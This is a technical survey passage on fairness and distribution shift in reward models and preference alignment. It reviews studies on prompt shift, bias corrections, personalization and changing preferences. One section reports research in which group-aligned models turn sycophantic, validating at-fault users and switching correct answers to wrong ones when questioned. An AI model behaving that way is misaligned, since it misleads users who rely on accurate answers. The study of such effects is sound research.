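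Better models cannot remove the errors caused by disagreement between groups. In medicine, a sharper image or a better classifier can reduce errors for everyone, because the patient either is or isn't ill. When two groups prefer opposite responses, each group's label is its own opinion, and a reward model that doesn't take group as an input must be wrong for one of them. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the share of comparisons on which they disagree. If that share rises from 10% to 40%, the lowest possible total rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and all of it could fall on one group.

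Threshold problems mostly disappear in preference data, because a comparison depends only on which response scores higher. They return if a developer uses a fixed cutoff, for example to block any response that the reward model scores below it.

The greatest difference is that a language model writes the responses its reward model scores, while a hospital's classifier has no influence on which X-rays arrive. Tuning a policy favors the highest-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates. In the earlier example of a joke that no rated pair contained, ω for the joke is about 100 after tuning. The X-rays from the outside hospitals were also new to Yang and colleagues' models, but nobody had selected them for their scores.

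## New prompts: tests on language models and reward models

In the invented example of policies P and Q, increasing the share of contested prompts was enough to make the policy that had been better for both groups the worse one. Real users also change what they ask, and researchers have begun to measure how much this harms model performance. Most of their tests measure average quality, but a few report separate results for different groups of people.

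### How much real prompts change

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They took the first prompt and response from 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

- by time, into twelve successive periods of equal size
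- by user group, into eight groups based on when a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day
- by place, into nine regions such as California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

Each test setting pairs training data from one part of the collection with new prompts from another. For example, a model trained on conversations from Tokyo and one trained on conversations from California both answer new prompts from California. GPT-4o judges which response is better. Seegmiller and Preum built 192 such settings and trained 81 mismatched models from three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to imitate the OpenAI responses and did not use preference tuning.

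MAUVE measures how similar two sets of prompts are by sorting the texts into clusters by meaning and comparing what share of each set falls into each cluster. A score of 1 means the two sets are alike, and random samples from WildChat scored 0.96.

| Training and test prompts differ in | Similarity (MAUVE) | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
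| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarize these results as a "73% average loss", which is the average of the three loss rates, not a 73% fall in quality. The figures show how often the matched model was better, but not by how much.

The lopsided results for user groups and places must come from the match between training and test prompts, not from some groups having better training data. The design includes every pair of groups in both directions, so better data for one group would favor the matched model in one direction and the mismatched model in the other.

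The result for time is probably milder because the matched and mismatched models share much of their training data. The matched model for a given period trains on everything up to and including that period. When one model trains on periods 0 to 5 and the other on periods 0 to 2, about half of the first model's data comes from the periods they share. A model trained only on the latest period might have won more often.

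### Why measured shift does not explain the loss

A developer could not have predicted the loss from prompt similarity (the MAUVE score) alone. Prompts were far more similar across user groups than across places, but the losses were almost equal. The loss rate across user groups was also twice the rate across time, even though prompts were slightly more similar across user groups.

Similarity was more informative within each way of dividing the data. When the data was divided by time, losses grew as the training data became older. The model trained on prompts from Tokyo, which were unusually similar to those from California, lost 77% of its comparisons on California prompts, compared with the usual 88%.

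One reason for the poor match overall may be that MAUVE reflects only how much the mix of prompts changes, while the bound on changes in group value also depends on how much a policy's value varies between prompts. Even a huge change in the mix doesn't lower value if the model answers every kind of prompt equally well, but a small change can lower it considerably if the newly common prompts are ones the model handles badly.

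Near-duplicate prompts may also have inflated the losses. Seegmiller and Preum removed identical prompts, but heavy users often reuse a template with small changes, so a matched model could have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Their examples from Massachusetts and Pennsylvania include fan fiction about a television series and scripts about college sports, which suggests that a few people may account for much of the data from some places.

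The study measures quality, not fairness. It groups users by when they arrived and how often they write, which may have little to do with their preferences. A single judge also applied the same standard to everyone. The results suggest that a model tuned on early users' prompts will serve later users worse than it could, but they do not show whether some of those later users lose more than others.

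### Reward models on unfamiliar text

Reward models also have to score prompts and responses unlike those in their training data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared explicit and implicit reward models. An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's hidden representation, the list of numbers the network produces after processing a prompt and response. An implicit reward model uses the score from direct preference optimization, β log(π/π₀), which depends on the probability the language model assigns to the exact words of the response.

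Explicit and implicit reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, starting from the same six language models. They were then tested on paraphrased and translated responses and on math and code problems. One kind counted as the winner if its accuracy was more than one percentage point higher. Explicit models were more robust to paraphrasing and translation, but implicit models did as well or better on math and code.

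Razin and colleagues attribute implicit models' weakness with new wording to how training changes the scores. Training that raises an implicit model's score for one response may not raise the score for a paraphrase, because the paraphrase contains different words. Explicit models handle paraphrases better when responses with similar meanings have similar hidden representations.

They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The models had to recognize routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%, although the implicit model could not produce any correct routes itself.

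This matters for the version of FARO that uses direct preference optimization, because its fairness constraints apply to an implicit reward. The groups' scores might be balanced for the responses in the dataset but not for paraphrases of them. Razin and colleagues compared only average accuracy, so it is an open question whether new wording harms some groups more than others.

More recent results also show that accuracy can be modest outside the training domains. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains specialist reward models in three domains and combines them into one. On the chat part of the RM-Bench benchmark, the combined model was 61.0% accurate, compared with 59.4% for the base model and 58.1% for a model trained on all three domains together. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), this part has only 129 prompts and tests whether a reward model can spot factual errors inserted into a response.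 With so few prompts, the differences could easily be due to chance, and all three models were only about ten points better than guessing. On creative writing, the combined model was 5.3 points ahead of the jointly trained one in a best-of-n test but 2.8 points behind when comparing pairs.

None of these accuracy figures separates people with different tastes. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety, is better suited to this. Each item has four responses in different styles and, for each response, three equivalent prompts that call for its style. A reward model that always favors one style will do well on the prompts that call for it and badly on the others. Separate results for each style would therefore show which users a reward model serves poorly.

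### What a test needs to reveal an inversion

To detect an inversion, a study must test at least two policies that the developer could have chosen, in both the old and the new conditions, and report results for each group. The WildChat study can show only an average loss, because the developer could not have chosen the matched model, which needs data from the new conditions, and the study doesn't measure benefit separately for groups with different preferences. The comparison of explicit and implicit reward models can reveal a reversal in average accuracy but not in fairness.

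Three other studies are more informative because they report results by demographic group. In the first two, as in FARO's test on BBQ, the groups are people the model makes decisions about, not people whose preferences it learned.

### A fairness correction that transferred

The most encouraging case is the Fairness Reward Model, which Hall and colleagues trained to recognize biased reasoning. They started with 4,395 BBQ questions about stereotypes. Four Llama models wrote step-by-step answers, and GPT-4o-mini labeled each of the 255,000 steps as biased or unbiased. They then trained a small language model to predict these labels.

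To decide a new case, a language model writes 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The Fairness Reward Model scores each step, and each chain's vote gets a weight proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the chain's average score and τ controls how much fairness counts. In one case, a chain that called a defendant low-risk because of his limited criminal history scored 0.93, and a chain that cited his race to call him high-risk scored 0.70. With τ = 0.2, the first chain gets about three times the weight of the second.

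Hall and colleagues applied the model to three new tasks without retraining it:

- In predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the gap between Black and white defendants in false positive rates fell by 25% to 75%.
- In moderating online comments, the gaps between comments mentioning different religions or sexual orientations fell by up to 40%.
- In inferring people's occupations from their biographies, the gap between men and women fell by more than 20%.

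Accuracy did not fall significantly on any task, and it rose by about four points on the moderation task. The correction still narrowed gaps on new prompts, but large gaps could remain. For comments mentioning Christians or Muslims, the original combined gap in true positive and false positive rates was above 60 points, so even a 40% reduction would have left more than 36 points.

The labels were also less reliable than Hall and colleagues suggest. They call GPT-4o-mini's 75% agreement with human annotators substantial, but 79% of all steps are labeled "unbiased", so a labeler could agree often by always giving that label. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.23 between GPT-4o-mini and the humans, compared with 0.61 among the humans. The transfer is more impressive given such noisy labels, but the model may have learned mainly to penalize any mention of a group.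 In one failure, a chain that mentioned a racial stereotype but based its decision on other facts scored slightly lower than one that relied on the stereotype.

The study found two inversions, which it could detect because it compared several methods on the new tasks. In the first, the reasoning came from Mistral, a language model outside the Llama family, and the correction made the gap in true positive rates between Black and white defendants larger than under a simple majority vote. The gap in false positive rates shrank by more, so the combined gap still fell. In the second, more serious case, an alternative reward model that learned from BBQ's own answers and judged whole chains of reasoning instead of single steps increased both measures of unfairness toward defendants. Training on the same fairness benchmark therefore reduced or increased bias on a new task, depending on how the researchers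 labeled the examples.

To get the result for Mistral, Hall and colleagues also had to change τ from 0.2 to 0.01, which makes even small differences in fairness scores decisive. With the two scores above, the fairer chain would get about ten billion times as much weight as the other. The reward model needed no retraining, but using it with a new language model was not entirely automatic.

### Anti-bias instructions in realistic hiring prompts

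An easier correction is to tell a language model not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this nearly eliminated bias in simple hiring tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked whether the effect held under more realistic prompts.

They gave models real résumés for jobs in information technology, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. The model had to decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. The realistic version added the job's location, the company's name and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The figures below are averages over the four instructions for prompts with information about Meta. A positive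 gap means the model chose Black candidates more often.

| Model | Gap with simple prompt (points) | Gap with realistic prompt (points) | Gap with realistic prompt after internal edit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | not tested |
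| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | not tested |

The models also favored women over men, though usually by a smaller margin. The racial gap was in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir, and it was about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning.

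Part of the increase probably comes from stricter selection. Mistral recommended interviewing 87% of candidates with the simple prompt but only 40% with the realistic one. When a model accepts almost everyone, few decisions are close enough for a slight preference to change them. All seven models fit this explanation. The two that still accepted about 80% or more had gaps below 4 points, while the five that accepted between 40% and 68% had gaps of 6.6 to 11.6.

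In a further test, asking commercial models to reason before answering reduced the average racial gap to under 4 points, even with Meta's description. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates then raised the gap to between 4.6 and 7.8 points and cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from about 80% to 20%. A developer who tests for bias with easy decisions may therefore miss a preference that matters when decisions are hard.

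These averages show erosion, because a gap near zero became a large one. They don't show whether the instructions widened the gap compared with giving no instruction, since every realistic prompt contained one. The results for individual instructions include inversions, although Karvonen and Marks do not describe them that way. With Mistral, the brief legal reminder left no racial gap on simple prompts, while a sterner warning against discrimination in either direction left a gap of 1.8 points. A developer relying on those results would have chosen the reminder, but on realistic prompts it left a gap of 14.4 points, compared with 4.1 for the warning.

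In five of the seven models, the instruction with the smallest racial gap on simple prompts did not have the smallest gap on realistic prompts. Picking one of the four instructions at random would miss the smallest gap about three quarters of the time, so the simple test barely helped in choosing between them. Most of the differences between instructions on simple prompts were also small enough to be chance, which is another reason not to rely on them.

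Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models internally. From an artificial dataset, they calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between prompts about Black and white people, and likewise for men and women. This gives a direction u for each attribute. While the model reads a new résumé, the edit changes its activity v at every layer to

v − (v·u − b)u

for each attribute, where b is the midpoint between the two groups. The component along u is then the same for every candidate. The edit reduced the average gaps to under 1 point in the table. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, although the artificial dataset had no such clues.

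The edit had some drawbacks. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted on the realistic prompt rose from 54% to 67%. Larger gaps remained for some individual instructions, up to 5.4 points between men and women.

The success of this correction is only partly relevant to preference groups. Fairness in this hiring case means making the same decision regardless of the candidate's group, so it makes sense to remove information about the group. But removing all information about people's preference groups would prevent a model from giving each group the responses it wants.

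### Side effects of aligning a model with one group

A developer could instead give each group its own version of a model. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how such versions respond to prompts outside the training data. They aligned four language models with 13 US demographic groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They used three methods for each group: a short description of the user, training on the group's preferred answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO). This produced 156 versions.

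Zhao and colleagues built their training data from opinion surveys, rewriting the questions as messages to a chatbot and treating each group's most common answer as its preferred response. On new survey questions, DPO improved the average match with every group's most common answer. The match rose from 40% to 53% for Democrats and from 35% to 42% for Republicans, so the gap between them doubled from about 6 points to 12. The original models matched men's answers 1.8 points more often than women's, while the aligned versions matched women's 4.6 points more often. In both comparisons, the lowest match rose even though the gap grew.

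Zhao and colleagues then tested the versions for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please users at the expense of accuracy. In some prompts, the user asked a factual question, then suggested a wrong answer or asked whether the model was sure. Other prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and excluded those that seemed to reveal the poster's demographic group. Human reviewers could still infer gender or marital status from some of the remaining posts.

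The group a model was aligned with had a noticeable but modest effect. Under DPO, versions aligned with Democrats were warmer in validating the people who wrote the posts than those aligned with Republicans, by an average of 0.27 on a five-point scale. When a user questioned a correct answer, the Republican versions switched to a wrong one more often, on 13% of all questions compared with 10% for the Democratic versions. Before alignment, these gaps were zero, because everyone would have used the same model and the factual questions gave no clue to anyone's group.

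The training method could matter much more. Versions trained only on preferred answers stated their judgments much more bluntly than those trained with DPO, with an average indirectness score of 1.9 compared with 3.3.

To separate the influence of the chosen group from other causes, Zhao and colleagues calculated the share of variation between DPO versions that was linked to the group and compared it with the share expected from randomly shuffled group labels.

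| Measure of sycophancy | Share linked to the group | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Validating the author of a post | 43.9% | 18.1% |
| Net accuracy lost when the user asks "are you sure?" | 32.0% | 14.7% |
| Changing a right answer to a wrong one | 27.4% | 12.8% |
| Responding to any belief the user states | 25.3% | 21.5% |
| Losing accuracy when the user is misleading | 14.8% | 11.3% |
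| Avoiding a direct judgment | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Accepting the author's account of events | 2.5% | 6.7% |

Only the first three shares were significantly above chance, and even for validation, more than half of the variation came from other sources. Most of the side effect therefore came from the starting model and the alignment process, not from the particular group. Each version was also trained only once, so some of the apparent differences between groups could disappear in a repeat run.

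Changes in validation may also reflect opinions the model learned rather than a greater tendency to please. One post came from a man who had left work for several hours to visit his grandmother in the hospital. The Democratic version of one model blamed his employer, while the Republican version defended workplace rules. The most similar question in their training data was whether people had reduced their working hours for their family, and Democrats and Republicans had given opposite answers.

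A single score for sycophancy would have hidden many of these changes, because some measures rose while others fell. An auditor using that score could have classed 9 of the 52 DPO versions as unchanged even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation.

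## New users, unlisted groups and changed preferences

A released model serves people who belong to none of the groups in its developer's data. This can matter a great deal. In the WildChat tests, models trained on one user group's prompts usually lost when they answered another group's. Fairness guarantees offer these people little protection. The max-min guarantee covers only the listed groups, so a policy could satisfy it and still be useless to an unlisted group.

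The max-min guarantee also protects a user outside the listed groups if the user's reward for every response is a weighted average of the groups' rewards and the user asks the same mix of questions. The policy's value to that user is then the same weighted average of the group values, so it cannot be lower than the lowest group value. For example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on groups whose values are 0.6 and 0.8, the policy's value to the user is 0.66. But if two listed groups disagree about length and both like a formal tone, no weighting of their rewards describes a user who wants slang.

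### Subgroups inside a listed group

Members of a listed group can also lack protection, because the group's value is an average over all its members. In an invented example, a developer lists younger and older users. Most older users want brief answers, but a subgroup wants step-by-step instructions. Policy R always answers briefly, which is worth 0.8 to most older users and 0.2 to the subgroup. Policy S gives somewhat fuller answers, which are worth 0.7 to most older users and 0.6 to the subgroup. Both policies are worth 0.75 to younger users, so older users always have the lowest group value.

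| Subgroup's share of older users | R for older users | S for older users | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.69 | R |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.68 | Tie |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.67 | S |

If the data come from a time when the subgroup's share was 10%, the developer picks R. When the share is 30%, R is worse than S by the same max-min standard. R still gives older users an average of 0.62, so a developer who had promised them an average of at least 0.6 would not notice the problem, even though 30% of them now get only 0.2.

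Listing the subgroup separately would solve the problem, because the lowest value would then be 0.2 under R and 0.6 under S, making S the max-min choice whatever the subgroup's size. But a developer can't list every subgroup. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 of them, most with too few comparisons for a useful estimate.

### A new user as a mixture of known tastes

Another approach is to learn a few typical tastes and work out where each new user stands among them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe a reward model that does this with K prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences that it learns from everyone's comparisons. In one version, user i's score for response y to prompt x is

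r(x, y, i) = f(y) · (w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + … + w_K g_K(x))

Here f(y) is a list of features of the response, and gₖ(x) describes which features matter under prototype k for prompt x. Each user has their own weights w, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. For a new user, PAL keeps f and the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than training a new reward model. Before the user has made any comparisons, PAL can use the average weights of the training users.

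A user's score is therefore a weighted average of the prototypes' scores, and in that case a max-min guarantee extends to users outside the listed groups. A policy that scores at least 0.6 for every prototype would also score at least 0.6 for every user whom PAL can represent, on the same prompts. PAL doesn't train such a policy, but a developer could train one using PAL's prototypes as the groups.

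Some users' preferences are not a mixture of the prototypes. In another version of PAL, each prototype is an ideal response, and PAL models a user's ideal as a weighted average of them. If the prototypes are a 200-word answer and a 500-word answer, PAL can represent someone who wants 350 words but not someone who wants 50. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalize to users outside the range of its prototypes, and they leave adding prototypes during deployment to future work.

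They tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts. Each new user supplied ten comparisons. The table shows how often each method predicted a user's other choices correctly:

| Method | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one model for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, a personalized form of DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, small version | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, large version | 92.8% | 91.6% |

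The large version of PAL was almost as accurate for new users as for familiar ones, but the preferences were simulated. The majority always preferred the longer summary and the minority always preferred the shorter one. PAL had two prototypes, so it had to learn only one number about each new user, and ten comparisons are plenty for that. The test shows that PAL can quickly recognize a familiar type of user, but it didn't include any unfamiliar types. PAL's 36-point lead over P-DPO also overstates its advantage, because P-DPO treats all new users alike and did not use their ten comparisons.

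Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on real people's choices between generated images, but only for people in the training data. PAL predicted 70.5% of these choices correctly, and the best earlier model predicted 68.0%. Even a version of PAL with a single prototype could beat the earlier model, which suggests that users in the dataset disagree little.

They also prove a bound for new users. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average extra loss from imperfect learning is at most

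√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

where D is the number of features, N the number of training users and m the number of comparisons from the new user. With 100 features and two prototypes, bringing each term down to 0.1 would take about a million training users and 200 comparisons from each new user. The proof assumes that new users come from the same population as the training users, so it does not cover an app that spreads from students to pensioners. It also limits only the average loss over new users. If one type makes up 2% of newcomers, PAL could fail for all of them and the average would hardly change.

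### Results with real newcomers

Predictions for real people are much less accurate. *PEBS* (2026) includes a reward model trained on the choices of 1,113 participants in PRISM, the dataset FARO also used. The model correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices made by 278 other participants. It had no information about individual users, so personalization might improve its accuracy. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses 40 real raters from the Reddit summary dataset, treating half as training users and half as newcomers.

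*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. Its 87 participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model wrote both responses, one with access to stored information about the participant and one without. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices and tested it only on people absent from its training data. It predicted 72.8% of choices correctly, compared with an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. However, the test covered only 291 pairs in which the participant had called one response "much better", and such choices are probably easier to predict.

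The same study shows that using a user's personal information does not necessarily produce a response the user prefers. With ordinary instructions, participants preferred the response that drew on their personal information 38.7% of the time and the other response 41.9%, and the rest were ties. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal information wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

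Simulated users are a weak substitute for such tests. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated and human judgments in matched experiments and found that simulations reproduce rough overall rankings of models. But they matched people's individual judgments much less well than people matched their own earlier answers. The simulated users were also far more alike than real ones, which is a serious flaw when testing whether a model can serve people with unusual tastes.

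### Users with rare preferences

Personalized reward models are less accurate for people whose tastes are rare. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this with simulated users in two datasets. In Personal-LLM, they created 100 users by combining the scores of ten existing reward models in different proportions. They defined a user's support rate as how often the other users would make the same choices, and the 15 users with the lowest support rates formed the minority. In DSP, each of 500 users preferred one of five styles, such as academic or literary. The minority consisted of the users who preferred any of three styles, each of which was preferred by 5% of users.

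All three personalized methods examined predicted the choices of users with common tastes more accurately than those of users with less common tastes. With one of them, P-RLHF, accuracy on Personal-LLM rose by about 5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in support rate. A method can use information about each user and still learn mostly from the majority, because common preferences supply most of the training signal.

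The proposed remedy, PAFO, has three steps:

1. Train a personalized reward model on everyone's comparisons. This model mainly reflects the majority.
2. Make a copy for each minority group and continue training it on that group's comparisons alone, which produces a specialist.
3. Train one final model on everyone's comparisons, starting from a minority specialist. It learns from the users' choices and also from the probabilities that other models give to those choices. For majority users these come from the model in step 1, and for minority users from their group's specialist.

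Copying probabilities in this way is called distillation. The final model doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to. The table gives the accuracy for each group:

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
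| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

PAFO improved on P-RLHF, the personalized method it builds on, for both groups in both datasets. On Personal-LLM, however, its gain over P-RLHF for the minority was less than a third of the specialist's, and a 16-point gap between majority and minority remained. Accuracy under PAFO still rose by about 4 points for every 10-point rise in support rate, although Zhao and colleagues say that PAFO breaks the link between accuracy and popularity.

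Some of these differences are also tiny. The Personal-LLM minority had 15 users with 20 test comparisons each, or 300 in total, so PAFO's lead over simply giving minority data extra weight (75.0% to 73.3%) is five comparisons.

PAFO's proof that distillation moves the model toward a Pareto improvement assumes that each specialist gives the user's choice at least as high a probability as the final model does. This assumption must have failed for some test pairs on Personal-LLM, because the final model was more accurate for majority users than the model it learned from.

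The experiments do not show how PAFO would perform for new users. On Personal-LLM, the test users were the same 100 as in training. Nearly all of each user's weight fell on one of the ten reward models, so the users had only about ten distinct tastes. PAFO learns a separate representation for each user, which a new user would lack, but it also takes as input examples of responses the user liked, which a new user could supply.

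### Representing disagreement without groups

A developer can also avoid groups altogether. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small ensemble of reward functions, each with a weight, and require the ensemble to disagree as often as people do. If 70% of people prefer the first of two responses, reward functions with a total weight of 0.7 should prefer it too. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

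average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε

where p* is the share of people who prefer the first response and p̂ is the total weight of the reward functions that do. The average is over prompts from a fixed distribution and pairs of responses from the starting model. Training needs several people's votes on each pair, but no information about who cast them.

A small ensemble is enough, however large the population. Picking k people at random and weighting their true reward functions equally would give an expected squared error of p*(1 − p*)/k on each pair, which is at most 1/(4k). Some ensemble of 25 reward functions therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01.

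The guarantee for new pairs limits the difference between the error on the data and the error on fresh pairs, after allowing for the noise from having only a few raters per pair. It holds for all ensembles of a given size at once, so it still applies to the one that training selects. But the bound is very loose. With four reward functions that are linear in 1,000 features, guaranteeing a margin of 0.1 would take more than a billion rated pairs, and even that margin is wide, since always guessing 50% keeps the squared error at or below 0.25. The fresh pairs must also come from the same prompts, starting model and population of raters.

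On four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward functions had lower error on new prompts than a single reward function that always sided with the majority could achieve. This is a weak baseline, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model also predicts probabilities and could assign 0.7 to a 70–30 split without an ensemble.

Even perfect calibration doesn't ensure that anyone gets a response they like. In an invented example, the available responses are formal or casual and short or long. Everyone cares more about tone than length, and half the people have exactly the opposite ranking to the other half:

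| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the people | Formal, short | Formal, long | Casual, short | Casual, long |
| The other half | Casual, long | Casual, short | Formal, long | Formal, short |
| Reward function 1 | Formal, long | Formal, short | Casual, long | Casual, short |
| Reward function 2 | Casual, short | Casual, long | Formal, short | Formal, long |

People split 50–50 on every pair of responses. The two reward functions rank the responses in opposite orders, so they also split 50–50, and the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. But policies tuned on these reward functions would write formal, long responses or casual, short ones, and everyone ranks those second or third. Halpern and colleagues recognize that many different populations produce the same pairwise votes, so no method can recover the real groups from anonymous votes.

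Unlike a max-min guarantee, the criterion also depends on the group mix. If a 50–50 population becomes 80–20, the weights are off by 0.3 and the squared error rises from 0 to 0.09. This matters most if the developer picks one of the tuned policies at random for each request, in proportion to its weight, and less if users choose the policy that suits them or see answers from several policies.

One refinement could harm small groups. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree strongly with the population as a whole, with a limited loss of calibration. They intend this to protect against extreme views, but it could also remove a reward function that represents a harmless but unusual taste.

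### Benchmarks for a wide range of preferences

A benchmark with many kinds of preference can show whether models serve only common tastes. *RMGAP* tested 24 reward models on 1,097 items, which pair four styles of response with prompts that call for each one. The highest scores were 69.97% for choosing between two responses and 49.27% for picking the right response out of four, where guessing would give 25%.

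The model with the best pairwise score was right 73.2% of the time on safety prompts but 65.9% on reasoning. The model that was best at picking from four responses ranked them in the same order for all three slightly different wordings of a prompt only 16% of the time. Such a model could treat two people with the same taste differently because they phrased their requests differently.

This variation between subjects is not a fairness gap between groups of people, since language models wrote the prompts and responses in *RMGAP*. Each prompt makes the desired style clear, so the benchmark tests whether a reward model can follow a stated preference. A user who doesn't explain what they want could fare worse.

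*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) comes closer to real groups, with 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities. In one task, a model reads a description of a community and a post, then picks the reply that the community liked most, usually out of four. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3% of the time. Predicting how support was divided among the replies was harder still, and the best Kendall's tau was only 0.17. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

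Accuracy was high for popular communities and fell significantly for those with few subscribers. This matches PAFO's finding about rare preferences, but with data from real people. Votes measure preference imperfectly because they also depend on how many people saw a reply.

Some of the apparent skill came from recognizing topics. In another task, models had to identify a community from a post, its replies and the share of support for each reply. GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time. It kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the support shares, so a model can evidently identify a community without knowing what its members prefer.

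### Unstable and changing preferences

All these methods assume that people's recorded choices will still reflect their preferences later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests this assumption with ten participants, who judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had first called it "slightly better". With only ten participants, these rates are imprecise.

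Suppose people have settled preferences but express them correctly with probability c each time. Two independent answers then agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², so 68% agreement corresponds to a c of 0.8. A reward model that predicted everyone's settled preferences perfectly would therefore match only 80% of their recorded choices.

Larger datasets show similar instability. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM where the same person had scored nearly identical prompts and responses. In 136 of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

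In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt and response were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, answers from people who have no real opinion. They attributed 14 to opinions that people form on the spot, which can change with whatever they happen to notice. Only one case looked like a genuine opinion that had not yet settled.

Ratings can also depend on how a prompt is worded. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, 16.7% of ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version of it. The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency does not just average out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6%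 of prompts.

Most of this is evidence that people answer unreliably, not that they change their minds. A true shift in preferences would move a group's choices in one direction, rather than both ways as random errors do. Neither study follows the same people's judgments of AI responses over months or years. Ghafouri and colleagues do cite a 1964 public opinion study in which people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related to their earlier answers.

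Unreliable answers alone can make a fairness gap misleading. If a reward model's true accuracy for a group is a, and members express their preferences correctly with probability c, its measured accuracy is

a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

Suppose c is 0.9 for group A and 0.7 for group B. A reward model that is perfect for both groups appears to be 90% accurate for A and 70% for B, even though there is no real gap. A model with a true accuracy of 75% for A and 100% for B appears to be 70% accurate for both, which hides a 25-point gap. A method that equalizes measured accuracy could therefore make a fair model unfair. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits explained little of the variation in consistency, so this problem may be less severe for demographic groups. It could be worse for groups that researchers form by clustering ratings.

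A real change in preferences is a different problem because developers can't detect it with old labels. Suppose a reward model is 80% accurate for both groups, and group B then reverses its choice on a random 20% of pairs. The model's accuracy for B falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The true accuracy gap between the groups is now 12 points, but repeated tests on the old labels will still show no gap.

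Relying on the old labels can also lead a developer to keep the wrong model. Suppose another reward model is 80% accurate for A but 70% for B, because it gets an extra 10% of B's pairs wrong. If B's members change their minds on exactly those pairs, this model becomes 80% accurate for B and the original one 70%, but the original still scores higher on the old labels.

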